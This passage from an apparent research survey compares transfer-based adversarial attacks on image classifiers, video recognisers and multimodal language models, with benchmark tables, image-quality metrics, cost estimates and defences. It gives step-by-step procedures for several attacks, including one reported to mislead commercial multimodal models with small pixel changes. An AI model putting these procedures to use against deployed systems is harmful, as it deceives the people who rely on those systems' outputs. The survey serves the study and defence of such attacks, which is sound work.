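Here F gives the middle-layer features of the image classifier. L_adv is I2V's loss, except that the attacker adds four different samples of random noise, ηₖ, to the clean photograph, which discourages the perturbation from fitting the training photographs too closely. For L_temp, copies of one photograph with different perturbations form a made-up clip in which nothing moves, and the loss drives the features of neighbouring copies apart. Even a still scene then has features like those of a series of unrelated pictures, whereas in a real clip the features stay similar as the pictures change slightly.

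To attack a longer clip, the attacker repeats the 32 frames until they cover it. Shifting the perturbation's starting point by up to eight frames left the success rate almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues obtained comparable results with only two alternating frames, which suggests that the change from frame to frame matters more than the variety of patterns.

With ResNet-101 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, BTC-UAP caused a mean error rate of 79.31% on Kinetics and 51.96% on UCF-101. A universal version of I2V caused 65.90% and 30.48%. These figures seem to include clips that the victim models misclassified without an attack, so they are not directly comparable with I2V's original results. On clean clips, the six Kinetics models had a mean accuracy of 71.4% and the UCF-101 models 90.4%. If the clips misclassified at first stayed misclassified under attack, BTC-UAP overturned about 71%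 of correct answers on Kinetics and 47% on UCF-101, and the universal I2V overturned about 52% and 23%.

BTC-UAP is still well ahead of universal I2V in the corrected figures, and an ablation links part of this lead to the temporal loss. The ablation compared two versions that take the same amount of computation. One used six noise samples and no temporal loss, while the other used four samples and compared each frame with its two neighbours. The second version was considerably stronger, so the gain does not come from extra computation alone.

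### Generators trained on photographs

BTC-UAP does not need a new optimisation for every clip, but it adds the same noise to all of them. A trained perturbation generator also avoids optimising for each clip, and it adapts the noise to each frame. Attacks on video models already used generative networks. Kim and colleagues mention a 2018 attack that trains a GAN to output universal perturbations and a 2022 attack that optimises a noise generator.

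GCMA (Generative Cross-Modal Attack), published in 2023, combines a perturbation generator with I2V's image surrogate. The attacker trains the generator on ImageNet, in a loop like CDA's and BIA's, and then uses it on video frames. *ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two additions in GCMA meant to reduce the gap between photographs and video. The first is a random motion module, which presumably supplies the movement that a single photograph lacks. The second is a temporal consistency loss, computed on the surrogate's middle-layer features.

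Once trained, a generator of this kind processes a 32-frame clip in 32 forward passes, whereas I2V needs 1,920 forward and backward passes with one surrogate. The later tests of video attacks discussed here do not show whether GCMA also transfers better. Gao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on I2V, do not include I2V, GLCE or GCMA among their baselines.

In *A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation*, Zhang, Sun and Fang (2026) use a generative network that accounts for time to produce a perturbation meant for many clips. BTC-UAP has the same goal but optimises the noise directly.

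### Editing a clip through a diffusion model

All the attacks so far add bounded noise. ReToMe-VA instead applies the methods of DiffAttack and ACA to video, using an image model, Stable Diffusion, as the generator to make changes that should look natural. The surrogate is a video recogniser that the attacker must be able to inspect, and the loss uses the correct action label.

Applying an image attack to each frame separately would cause two problems. The edits would differ from one frame to the next, so that a texture might flicker or an outline jump. Carrying a gradient through several denoising steps for all the frames at once would also take a great deal of memory. ReToMe-VA addresses the memory problem by attacking at each denoising step instead of once at the start:

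1. DDIM inversion takes every frame back 5 of the sampler's 20 steps, to a slightly noisy latent.
2. The diffusion model estimates the noise in the current latents. The attacker uses the estimate to predict the finished frames and gives these to the video surrogate.
3. The optimiser adjusts the latents to raise the surrogate's loss on the correct label. A second loss keeps the self-attention maps close to those of the original clip, as in DiffAttack.
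4. After a set number of such updates, the sampler takes one denoising step, and the attack continues from the new latents.

The gradient passes through a single noise estimate each time, whereas in DiffAttack it has to pass through all 5 steps. The number of updates per step rises from 4 to 6, 8, 10 and 12, for a total of 40. The early steps settle the layout, so making fewer updates there leaves the scene largely unchanged.

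#### Merging tokens across frames

The second part of the method keeps the frames consistent. Inside the diffusion model's self-attention layers, each frame is represented by feature vectors called tokens, one for each position in a grid. Token merging finds tokens in different frames that are nearly the same, such as those for one patch of a wall, and merges them into one for the attention step. The merged positions all receive the same output, so the attack tends to alter that patch in the same way in every frame.

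Suppose a clip has 8 frames with L tokens each, and the attacker selects one frame in every four as a destination. The other 6 frames contain 6L source tokens. With a merging ratio of 0.5, the attacker merges half of these into the destination tokens they most resemble, choosing the half with the closest matches. This leaves 3L source tokens and 2L destination tokens. The attacker then repeats the procedure with one of the two destination frames as the source and merges another 0.5L tokens, so the attention layer processes 4.5L tokens instead of 8L. Afterwards, the attacker copies the output for each merged token back to the positions of all the tokens it combines.

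Merging also lets the gradient for one frame include information from other frames that share its token, much as blending does in GLCE. Gao and colleagues expect this to improve transfer as well as consistency.

#### ReToMe-VA's results

Gao and colleagues tested ReToMe-VA on 400 Kinetics clips that all nine of their video models (five convolutional networks and four transformers) classified correctly. The strongest baseline with a pixel budget was Temporal Translation (TT), which optimises a perturbation over copies of the clip shifted in time. The table gives mean success rates in per cent for four of the surrogates. The means are calculated from the published figures and exclude the surrogate itself.

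| Surrogate | Convolutional victims, TT | Convolutional victims, ReToMe-VA | Transformer victims, TT | Transformer victims, ReToMe-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-50 (convolutional) | 77.2 | 76.6 | 6.6 | 32.6 |
| TPN-50 (convolutional) | 65.3 | 63.4 | 5.9 | 25.2 |
| VTN (transformer) | 18.7 | 30.6 | 54.1 | 69.0 |
| Motionformer (transformer) | 20.4 | 46.3 | 69.3 | 82.0 |

When both surrogate and victim are convolutional, bounded noise does as well as the diffusion-based ReToMe-VA. ReToMe-VA has a large lead when one is convolutional and the other is a transformer, which agrees with DiffAttack's results on images. It also leads by about 13 to 15 percentage points when a transformer surrogate is used against other transformers. Even so, attacks made with a convolutional surrogate fool transformers in only a quarter to a third of cases. I2V was tested only on convolutional victims, so its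 success rates may be a poor guide to how well it would work against transformers.

Applied frame by frame with Slow-50 as the surrogate, ACA fooled the other eight models 37.4% of the time on average, compared with 54.6% for ReToMe-VA. It also changed the frames more, with an LPIPS of 0.24 compared with 0.10. On a measure of smooth motion, ReToMe-VA scored 95.6%, the highest of the nine unrestricted attacks tested, though a texture-based attack reached 95.5% and ACA 94.1%. ACA and ReToMe-VA therefore differ more visibly in individual frames than in the smoothness of motion.

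### Models that answer questions about a video

A video-based multimodal language model takes in a clip and a question and replies in words. Its vision encoder turns frames into features, and a projector converts these into a form its language model can use. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended I2V to such models with an attack called I2V-MLLM, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. The attack computes its perturbations with PGD and has no generator. It uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, only to write captions for the attack and judge the attacked models' answers.

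The surrogate is a model for still images, such as BLIP-2. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker divides the clip into short segments and takes the first frame of each, so that these key frames make up 30% of the clip.
2. The surrogate's vision encoder computes a feature vector for each patch of each key frame. The attacker averages these vectors over time and, separately, over the area of each frame, and lowers the cosine between the clean and perturbed averages.
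3. The projector processes the same features. The attacker lowers the cosine between its clean and perturbed outputs, and also between its perturbed outputs and the features of a caption. For the question "What is the man doing?" and the answer "eat", the caption is "The man is eating".
4. After 50 PGD updates with a budget of 16, the attacker copies the noise from each key frame to the rest of its segment.

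The last step, copying the noise to other frames, matters because victim models sample only some frames of a clip, and the attacker does not know which. Without this step, many of the sampled frames would be clean. Copying the noise raised the mean success rate from 32.65% to 57.98%. Moving the noise along with the objects in the scene worked less well, at 42.69%, perhaps because the motion estimate distorted the noise.

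The captions contain the correct answers, which a real attacker might have to guess, but this knowledge raises the success rate only slightly. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 49.36% of the time with captions and 48.34% with the questions alone.

#### Comparison with I2V

Huang and colleagues tested four models, each with a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Vicuna, so the results are for fairly small open models. On MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips, I2V-MLLM had a mean success rate of 57.98% with BLIP-2 as the surrogate, compared with 35.80% for I2V. On a second set, MSRVTT-QA, the rates were 60.76% and 30.17%.

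These rates overstate the damage because they include answers that change from right to wrong but not those that change from wrong to right. For example, an earlier attack called FMM, computed on the model VideoChat, had a success rate of 20.74% on Video-LLaMA. But Video-LLaMA answered 54.08% of questions correctly under that attack and 53.81% without it. The attack made about a fifth of its correct answers wrong, but at least as many wrong answers became right.

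Accuracy over all the questions avoids this problem and shows the difference between the two attacks more clearly. On MSVD-QA, the four victim models had a mean accuracy of 56.0% on clean clips, 47.8% under I2V and 26.8% under I2V-MLLM. The same perturbations also worsened the models' descriptions of the clips, although the attacker had computed them for question answering. VideoChat's description score fell from 54.2 to 7.0 on a scale of 0 to 100.

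Part of the advantage over I2V may come from the surrogate model, because Huang and colleagues ran I2V on CLIP's image encoder and their own attack on BLIP-2. The table gives success rates against each victim on MSVD-QA, in per cent.

| Victim | I2V, computed on CLIP | I2V-MLLM, computed on BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 32.17 | 48.39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 33.39 | 45.54 |
| VideoChat | 41.13 | 63.09 |
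| Video-LLaMA | 36.51 | 74.91 |

The lead is 12 to 16 percentage points on the first two victims and 22 to 38 on the last two. Huang and colleagues also tracked how the features moved during the attack, as Wei and colleagues had done for I2V. The correlation with BLIP-2 was exactly 1 for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, and lower but still above 0.90 for the other two victims.

It would explain this pattern if VideoChat and Video-LLaMA used the same vision encoder as BLIP-2. The attacker would then have direct access to the part of the victim that the attack disrupts, and the high success rates would not show that the attack transfers between different encoders. Huang and colleagues do not name the victims' encoders, so it is unclear whether they did. The results on Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, where the attack succeeded slightly less than half the time, probably give a better estimate of how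 well it transfers. Running I2V on BLIP-2's own encoder would show how much of the remaining lead comes from the projector and the captions.

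## Comparison with pixel-level attacks on transfer, visibility and cost

The attacks described so far fall into five families, which differ in what the attacker optimises and when most of the computing happens.

| Family | What the attacker optimises | What limits the change | When the computing takes place | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level (PGD) | The pixel values of one image | A budget ε for each pixel value | For each image, over ten to several hundred gradient steps | A surrogate classifier |
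| Trained generator (CDA, BIA, GAMA) | The generator's weights | The same budget, through a projection | In advance, for hours, then one forward pass per image | A surrogate and a large set of photographs |
| Latent edit (DiffAttack, ACA) | The latent code of one photograph | The starting latent and any losses that preserve structure | For each image, with the image generator in the loop | A surrogate and a pretrained image generator |
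| Generation from scratch (AdvDiff, VENOM) | The noise and denoising steps behind a new picture | The requested class, which people have to confirm | For each image, during sampling | The victim or a surrogate, and a generator that accepts a class or prompt |
| Image-to-video (I2V, GCMA) | The pixels of each frame in I2V, a generator's weights in GCMA | A budget ε for each pixel value in each frame | For each clip in I2V, in advance in GCMA | An image classifier, plus photographs for GCMA |

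### Transfer on a shared benchmark

Researchers who propose an attack also choose its baselines, so a benchmark that runs many attacks under the same conditions is better evidence. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested attacks of every type on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a budget of 16 and, by default, a ResNet-50 surrogate.

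The table gives percentage success rates for seven of these attacks. The means, calculated from the published figures, cover three convolutional victim models (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The benchmark lists CDA as "CDTP" and the generator TAP as "LTP".

| Attack | Family | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|
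| I-FGSM | Pixel-level | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| MI-FGSM | Pixel-level | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| MEF | Pixel-level | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| OPS | Pixel-level | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| CDA | Trained generator | 97.8 | 60.8 |
| TAP | Trained generator | 99.0 | 78.9 |
| DiffAttack | Latent edit | 49.9 | 41.7 |

I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random starting point, and both generators beat it by a wide margin. Early papers on generators often used baselines about as strong as I-FGSM. Pixel-level attacks have improved greatly since then. MEF searches for a perturbation that still works if the image shifts slightly, and OPS combines gradients from randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. OPS matches the generators on convolutional victim models and beats TAP by 16 percentage points on transformers.

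The benchmark has some weaknesses as a comparison between families. Five of its seven generative attacks fool VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, which suggests some of the generators learned from a different surrogate. The lead author also helped develop some of the pixel-level attacks. Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons across categories can mislead, partly because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. The figures still rule out a general claim that generators transfer better than pixel-level attacks.

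Comparisons among pixel-level attacks also often use weak baselines. Wang and colleagues found that some newer attacks, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, transfer less well than the older VMI-FGSM. An attack can therefore outperform several recent ones without being among the strongest.

#### Targeted attacks

Generators once had a much larger lead when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. In 2021, *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* reported that its generative attack, TTP, computed on a VGG-19, made a ResNet-50 give the chosen label for 47.1% of images. The paper described this as 771% better than the best image-by-image attack, which implies that attack succeeded on about 5% of images.

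Generators have since lost that lead. In the 2026 benchmark, TTP's mean targeted success rate over the same seven victims was 36.6%, and M3D, a later generator, reached 61.9%. The pixel-level attack L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to use at each step, reached 77.6%. A simpler pixel-level attack, which only raises the score of the chosen label, reached 14.6%. All the pixel-level attacks ran for 300 steps in this test, instead of the ten used for untargeted attacks, so their gains required more computing time.

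### What can reverse a ranking

The comparison depends on which models are attacked. CDA beats MEF on the convolutional models but loses by 21 points on the transformers. Among the transformers, CDA fools Visformer, which mixes convolution with attention, on 91.6% of images but ViT on only 38.3%, so a comparison that included Visformer and omitted ViT would favour CDA. The version of a model matters too. Wang and colleagues note that recent ResNet weights in a standard software library were trained with stronger data augmentation and resist attacks better than the old ones.

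The ranking of attacks can change with the surrogate. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compared its own attack, LTA, with seven others on three surrogates. With ResNet-50, the pixel-level attack P2FA had a mean success rate of 83.4% and ILPD, also pixel-level, had 74.4%. With VGG-16, P2FA fell to 67.5% and ILPD rose to 79.3%. DiffAttack was slightly behind the pixel-level GI-FGSM with ResNet-50 and nine points ahead of it with VGG-16. These means include victims that match the surrogate.

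**The training data.** Only trained generators depend on this choice. GAMA's clear lead over TAP with PASCAL-VOC photographs, for example, largely vanished with MS-COCO.

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) computed a conventional pixel-level attack on ResNet-50 and tested it on DenseNet-121. The attack's success rate was 5.2% with a perturbation budget (ε) of 4, 15.4% with 8 and 43.4% with 16. A latent edit has no such limit and therefore only one success rate to compare, so the ε chosen for the pixel-level attack can decide which method does better. The latent edit in the same test succeeded on every image, but the test used only one victim model and one weak baseline, so it is little guide to how the edit would rank elsewhere.

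LTA optimises the code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without any denoising steps. It penalises pixel changes above 16 instead of clipping them, so it can exceed that budget, which matters a great deal when comparing its results with those of other attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled the four transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best baseline. On VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, it averaged 89.0%, below P2FA's 93.0%.

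Some of these images exceed the limit of 16. If no pixel value changes by more than 16, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is at least 24.0 decibels. P2FA's images averaged 26.9 decibels, but LTA's averaged 22.3 with ResNet-50 and 18.8 with VGG-16, which correspond to typical pixel changes of about 20 and 29. Varying LTA's stated budget from 4 to 32 barely changed the success rate, so the penalty seems to have little effect on the attack.

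Shaar and colleagues did not include OPS among their baselines, but the two sets of experiments give similar results for P2FA and DiffAttack, so a rough comparison is reasonable. OPS, which works within a fixed budget, would then be ahead of LTA, with 94.8% on transformers and 98.7% on convolutional victims.

Comparisons between latent edits use weaker baselines. *TRAIL* (2025) reports success rates at least 7.8% above DiffAttack's with convolutional surrogates and 4.1% above them with transformers. On the 2026 benchmark, an attack that beat DiffAttack by that much would still be far behind MEF and OPS.

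### Current transformers and commercial models

The four transformers in these tests are designs from 2020 and 2021 that sort photographs into ImageNet's categories. People now more often encounter image recognition through multimodal language models. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain that older attacks matter for these models because the image encoder has often already been trained on images and can retain its weaknesses. If an altered picture produces misleading features in the encoder, the language model receives false information about the scene.

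Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 attack and vulnerability studies. Of these, 58 use image or video inputs, but only four specifically target video. The evidence is therefore much stronger for still images than for video.

The latest results on commercial models come from a pixel-level attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, introduced VISTA, which tries to make a model describe a scene of the attacker's choice. It has two versions. VISTA-Proxy never queries the victim, while VISTA-Victim sends it a limited number of questions to learn which parts of the picture matter to it. The procedure runs as follows:

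1. The attacker covers parts of the photograph and questions a multimodal model about each version. One prompt asks for a neutral description, another asks about the target concept, and a third suggests that the target is present.
2. The changes in the answers give every 32 × 32 pixel patch a score for its influence. VISTA-Proxy obtains these answers from an open model, and VISTA-Victim from the victim itself.
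3. Patches with high scores receive more weight in the gradient and may use the full budget ε. The rest receive a smaller allowance.
4. The attacker optimises the pixels against several open models at once, including CLIP, its relative SigLIP and the self-supervised encoder DINOv2.
5. The attacker sends the finished image to the victim.

The victim models were GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. VISTA-Proxy succeeded in up to 93% of cases and VISTA-Victim in up to 97%, with a PSNR above 30 decibels, or a typical pixel change of less than about 8 on a 0–255 scale. These are the best rates, not the averages, that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report for their own attack, and all three companies have since released newer models. The results still show that an attacker can mislead recent commercial systems with bounded pixel noise, without a generative model or access to the victim's weights.

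Independent tests on commercial systems are rarer. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) evaluated 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences and included Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. It argues that earlier research lacked a systematic and comprehensive evaluation.

### What the image-quality scores measure

Papers on latent edits often report somewhat lower transfer than pixel-level attacks but claim that their images look better. They support this claim with four scores, each measuring something different.

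PSNR restates the size of the pixel change. If r is the root-mean-square change on the scale of 0 to 255, then

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

A higher value means a smaller change. The score takes no account of where the change lies or what pattern it forms.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images one small window at a time. In each window it uses the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σₐᵦ between the images a and b:

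SSIM = [(2μₐμᵦ + c₁) / (μₐ² + μᵦ² + c₁)] · [(2σₐᵦ + c₂) / (σₐ² + σᵦ² + c₂)]

The constants c₁ = 6.5 and c₂ = 58.5 prevent division by very small numbers. Identical windows score 1. If an attacker changes every pixel value in a window by exactly 16, PSNR is always 24.0 decibels, but SSIM depends on the change and the window. Brightening a grey window from 120 to 136 gives an SSIM of 0.99. Random changes of +16 and −16 on a plain sky give 0.19, because they add a pattern that the original lacked. The same noise on foliage with a standard deviation of 50 gives 0.95, because the existing texture hides it.

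LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), the feature comparison from the DiffAttack tests, is a weighted sum of the differences at several layers of the pretrained network. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgements of similarity. A score of zero means no difference.

FID, which compares whole collections of images, uses the features that the classifier Inception-v3 computes for each collection. It compares the means m and covariance matrices C of these features:

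FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

FID and LPIPS both rely on neural network features, which adversarial perturbations are meant to disrupt. A successful attack could therefore raise both scores without making the images look any worse to a person.

#### Low pixel change and natural appearance

Shaar and colleagues measured all four scores and also asked eight people whether single images looked original or modified. Each set contained 50 images. The table gives the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The second row is for photographs that passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder without an attack.

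| Images | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Judged original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | – | – | – | – | 91.5 |
| Encoded and decoded only | 26.0 | 0.843 | 0.118 | 34.6 | – |
| P2FA (pixel-level) | 26.9 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 | 11.5 |
| GI-FGSM (pixel-level) | 25.9 | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 | 19.2 |
| DiffAttack (latent edit) | 23.3 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| LTA (latent edit) | 22.3 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 | 19.0 |

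Of the four attacks, P2FA changed the pixels least, but viewers noticed it most often. DiffAttack changed them considerably more and was the hardest to notice. Keeping pixel changes small is therefore a different aim from making the picture look natural. Even encoding and decoding an image with the autoencoder, without any attack, changes pixel values by about 13 on average, slightly more than P2FA's whole attack.

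Viewers judged LTA's images original about as rarely as GI-FGSM's, so working in a latent space does not by itself make an attack hard to see. Shaar and colleagues call their study small and say its result indicates only a direction. DiffAttack's lead is large enough to take seriously, but viewers still marked 43% of its images as modified, compared with 8.5% of clean photographs.

Pixel-level attacks can also be made less visible. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) averages several adversarial versions of the same photograph, which cancels noise that differs between runs. For one standard attack, this lowered FID from 95.5 to 70.0 and improved transfer.

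*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) argues that the visibility of attacks should be compared at equal success rates rather than at a single budget (ε), because a strong transfer attack can reach a given success rate with a smaller budget. If one attack needs a budget of 16 to fool 43% of victims and another needs only 8, the second guarantees a PSNR of at least 30 decibels instead of 24. At high success rates, pixel-level attacks with the paper's added regularisation beat attacks designed to be hard to see. The paper acknowledges that its scores are no substitute for human perception.

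### Smooth changes, resizing and transfer

Chen and colleagues argue that pixel-level attacks leave high-frequency noise that fits only the surrogate, while a diffusion model's denoising steps remove it. High-frequency noise varies sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas a low-frequency change shifts gradually over a wide area.

Resizing an image can erase a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel but preserve a coarser one. Suppose an attacker adds +10, −10, +10, −10 to a row of four pixels, and the victim's software halves the width by averaging each pair of neighbours. The changes cancel, leaving the two new pixels unaltered. If the attacker adds +10, +10, −10, −10 instead, the new pixels change by +10 and −10.

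Shaar and colleagues tested the first part of the argument by splitting the perturbations on 100 images into frequencies. LTA's perturbations were much lower in frequency than those of any other attack they tested, including DiffAttack. LTA also works at 256 × 256 pixels, while most of the models it attacks take 224 × 224, so its perturbations have to remain effective after the images are shrunk at least slightly.

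It is less clear that LTA transfers because its perturbations are low-frequency. The attack optimises its code under random resizing, interpolation and cropping, which should by itself help a perturbation survive those changes. But removing this step from the version without smoothing lowered mean success only from 98.1% to 96.8%, so most of the transfer comes from something else.

A further ablation counts against the frequency explanation. When Shaar and colleagues smoothed the changes to the latent code every ten steps, success fell from 96.8% to 82.0%. If smooth changes transferred best, more smoothing should not have reduced success so much. But the smoothing also reduced the typical pixel change from about 26 to 18, so the smaller perturbation may explain the drop. A fair test would hold the perturbation size constant and vary only the frequency.

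The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes pixel-level attacks that use each idea separately, without a generative model. TIM smooths the gradient before each step. It averaged 47.9% on the convolutional victims and 18.5% on the transformers, slightly less than the 49.6% and 22.8% of MI-FGSM, the attack it builds on. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and it reached 64.8% and 40.5%. Preparing for resizing therefore helps a pixel-level attack considerably, but smoothing alone does not help against undefended models.

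### Whether the original label still applies

If an attack edits a photograph without limiting pixel changes, or generates an image from scratch, the intended label may not fit the result. The classifier may therefore not have made a mistake even when the attack is counted as a success. Keeping the pixel changes small largely avoids this problem.

If a share S of the attacked images changes the victim's prediction and people still see the original label in a share H, the share that meets both conditions lies between S + H − 1 and the smaller of S and H. With S = 50% and H = 94%, it is between 44% and 50%. With S = 12% and the same H, it is between 6% and 12%, so up to half of the apparent successes could be invalid images. The lower end is often more realistic, because a good classifier will also stop predicting the original label when it no longer fits the image. Counting these invalid images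 as successes inflates transfer rates in particular, as the VENOM comparison suggested.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that uncontrolled changes can remove most of the original meaning and defeat the purpose of the attack, so DiffAttack uses a short inversion and a structure loss. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, even slight changes to a latent code can alter the meaning severely. Optimising for likeness and attack success together may also achieve success by sacrificing likeness, so APA keeps the two goals separate.

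Other researchers have responded with human studies, several of which support the attacks. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a GAN to make 4,800 misleading pictures of ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object, and had three online workers label each one. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of the pictures. The rate was 99.7% when the attack altered the generator's noise inputs, which control fine detail, and 98.7% when it altered the style inputs, which make coarser changes. A few of the coarser changes made the picture unrecognisable to the workers.

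*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) recruited 60 people to label 200 images, with an option for "Other / I don't know". They saw the adversarial images before the clean ones, so they could not use the clean ones to work out the answers. The majority chose the correct class for 94% of the modified photographs. They did less well on images generated from scratch, and the paper concludes that the label is harder to preserve in such images. In an earlier study by Song and colleagues, votes on generated digits and faces confirmed between 84% and 91% of targeted attacks, which is consistent with that conclusion.

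Majority votes can hide a lot of doubt. If each of three workers independently has a 90% chance of naming the intended class, the majority is right 97% of the time. With 60 people, a picture that a third of them misread would still usually count as valid. *Defuse* (2021) measured agreement directly on generated digits and house numbers. People agreed slightly less often on the images that a classifier misclassified than on the others, so some of the classifier's errors were on ambiguous pictures.

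*SCOOTER* found little evidence that visible damage explains transfer. For each attack, it compared how natural people found an image with how many other models the image fooled. The correlations were close to zero, and their sign varied between attacks. If obvious edits caused most of the transfer, the less natural images should have fooled more models. This result does not settle the dispute about labels, because an image can look natural and still show a different object.

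The human studies tested specific attacks at specific settings, so their results do not apply to an attack that makes larger edits. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues estimate that nearly half the images from two attacks were invalid. If a paper reports only success rates and FID, readers cannot tell what share of its images are valid.

### Computing time per image

Shaar and colleagues timed several attacks on 100 images, one at a time, on the same model of graphics card (a Tesla V100).

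| Attack | Family | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | Pixel-level | 0.53 |
| BFA | Pixel-level | 2.15 |
| ILPD | Pixel-level | 4.89 |
| P2FA | Pixel-level | 22.71 |
| LTA | Latent edit | 38.14 |
| DiffAttack | Latent edit | 68.42 |

Pixel-level attacks are therefore not always fast. P2FA takes 43 times as long as GI-FGSM, while DiffAttack takes only three times as long as P2FA. Wang and colleagues point out that many recent attacks are strong because they compute gradients on several altered copies of an image at each step. They ask researchers to report this computation along with the success rate.

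Once trained, a generator is far faster. In the DiffAttack tests described earlier, the generator BIA took 0.01 seconds per image, MI-FGSM 0.2 seconds and DiffAttack 29.9 seconds. Plain PGD with the same ten steps would take about as long as MI-FGSM, since computing gradients takes nearly all the time in both. DiffAttack's time differs by a factor of more than two between the two sets of measurements, so small differences between the sets mean little.

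The generator repays its training after N images, where

N = training time / (time per image of the alternative − time per image of the generator)

The table uses the 12 hours (43,200 seconds) of training that Yang and colleagues reported for BIA. The row for 300 steps is an estimate based on the assumption that the time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

| Alternative to BIA | Seconds per image | Images needed to repay 12 hours of training |
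|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 0.2 | About 227,000 |
| MI-FGSM, 300 steps | 6 | About 7,200 |
| DiffAttack | 29.9 | About 1,450 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the training time and the attack times come from different experiments. Using PDCL-Attack's training time of 33 hours would multiply each figure by 2.75. An attacker with a handful of photographs has no reason to train a generator, and even an attacker with 100,000 photographs would finish sooner with ten-step MI-FGSM.

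Targeted pixel-level attacks often run for 300 steps, so a generator takes less total computation, including training, after several thousand images. If each target label needs its own generator, as with TTP, the attacker has to reach that number for every label. For video at 25 frames per second, a generator takes less total computation than DiffAttack after about one minute of footage and less than ten-step MI-FGSM after about two and a half hours.

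## How defences fare against generated attacks

A defender can process the image before the classifier sees it, train the classifier to resist attacks, or look for signs of tampering. Most published tests of these defences use pixel-level attacks, so there is less evidence on how they fare against attacks that use a generative model. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe diffusion-based attacks and diffusion-based defences as largely separate lines of research, each with its own benchmarks and assumptions about the attacker.

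### Filtering the input

A median blur replaces each pixel value with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it. If an attack raises one pixel in a flat grey area from 120 to 130, the median is still 120, so the blur restores the pixel. If the attack raises five of the nine values to 130, the median becomes 130 and the blur does not remove the change.

JPEG compression represents each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the finer ones. With a rounding step of 10, a strength of 43 becomes 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 44 has no effect, but one that raises it to 46 changes the stored value to 50.

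The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) is a network trained to remove perturbations. Aich and colleagues tested it and a median blur against GAMA and earlier generators, all trained on PASCAL-VOC with a DenseNet169 surrogate. The table gives the mean accuracy, in per cent, of three ImageNet classifiers. The figures without a defence are calculated from the main GAMA tests.

| Attack | No defence | Median blur | NRP |
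|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 70.1 | 62.4 |
| CDA | 51.0 | 47.5 | 43.8 |
| TAP | 41.9 | 38.8 | 37.7 |
| BIA | 39.4 | 38.6 | 34.8 |
| GAMA | 28.7 | 37.0 | 26.1 |

NRP made the classifiers less accurate under every attack than they were with no defence, and it lowered their accuracy on clean images by 11.5 percentage points. The blur helped appreciably only against GAMA, reducing its lead over BIA from almost 11 points to less than two. Much of GAMA's advantage may therefore lie in fine detail that a small filter removes. Aich and colleagues call the third classifier DenseNet121 in one place and DenseNet169 in another, but this discrepancy affects the undefended means by less than two points.

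JPEG compression gave video recognisers almost no protection in the tests reported in *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Under a PGD attack, a Non-local video recogniser classified 8.9% of UCF-101 clips correctly both with and without compression. Against perturbations computed on another video model, compression raised mean accuracy only from 32.3% to 34.5%.

Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack, the latent edit described earlier, against four other defences. It was the strongest attack against two of them, a trained denoiser and random resizing with padding. It did less well against randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and picks the most common label. The smoothed classifier kept 52.8% accuracy under DiffAttack, compared with 37.1% under the pixel-level PI-FGSM and 29.0% under NCF, which recolours the photograph. Smoothing is designed for small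 changes to pixel values, and recolouring can change them greatly.

### Training the classifier on attacked images

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training of the classifier. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The optimiser then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

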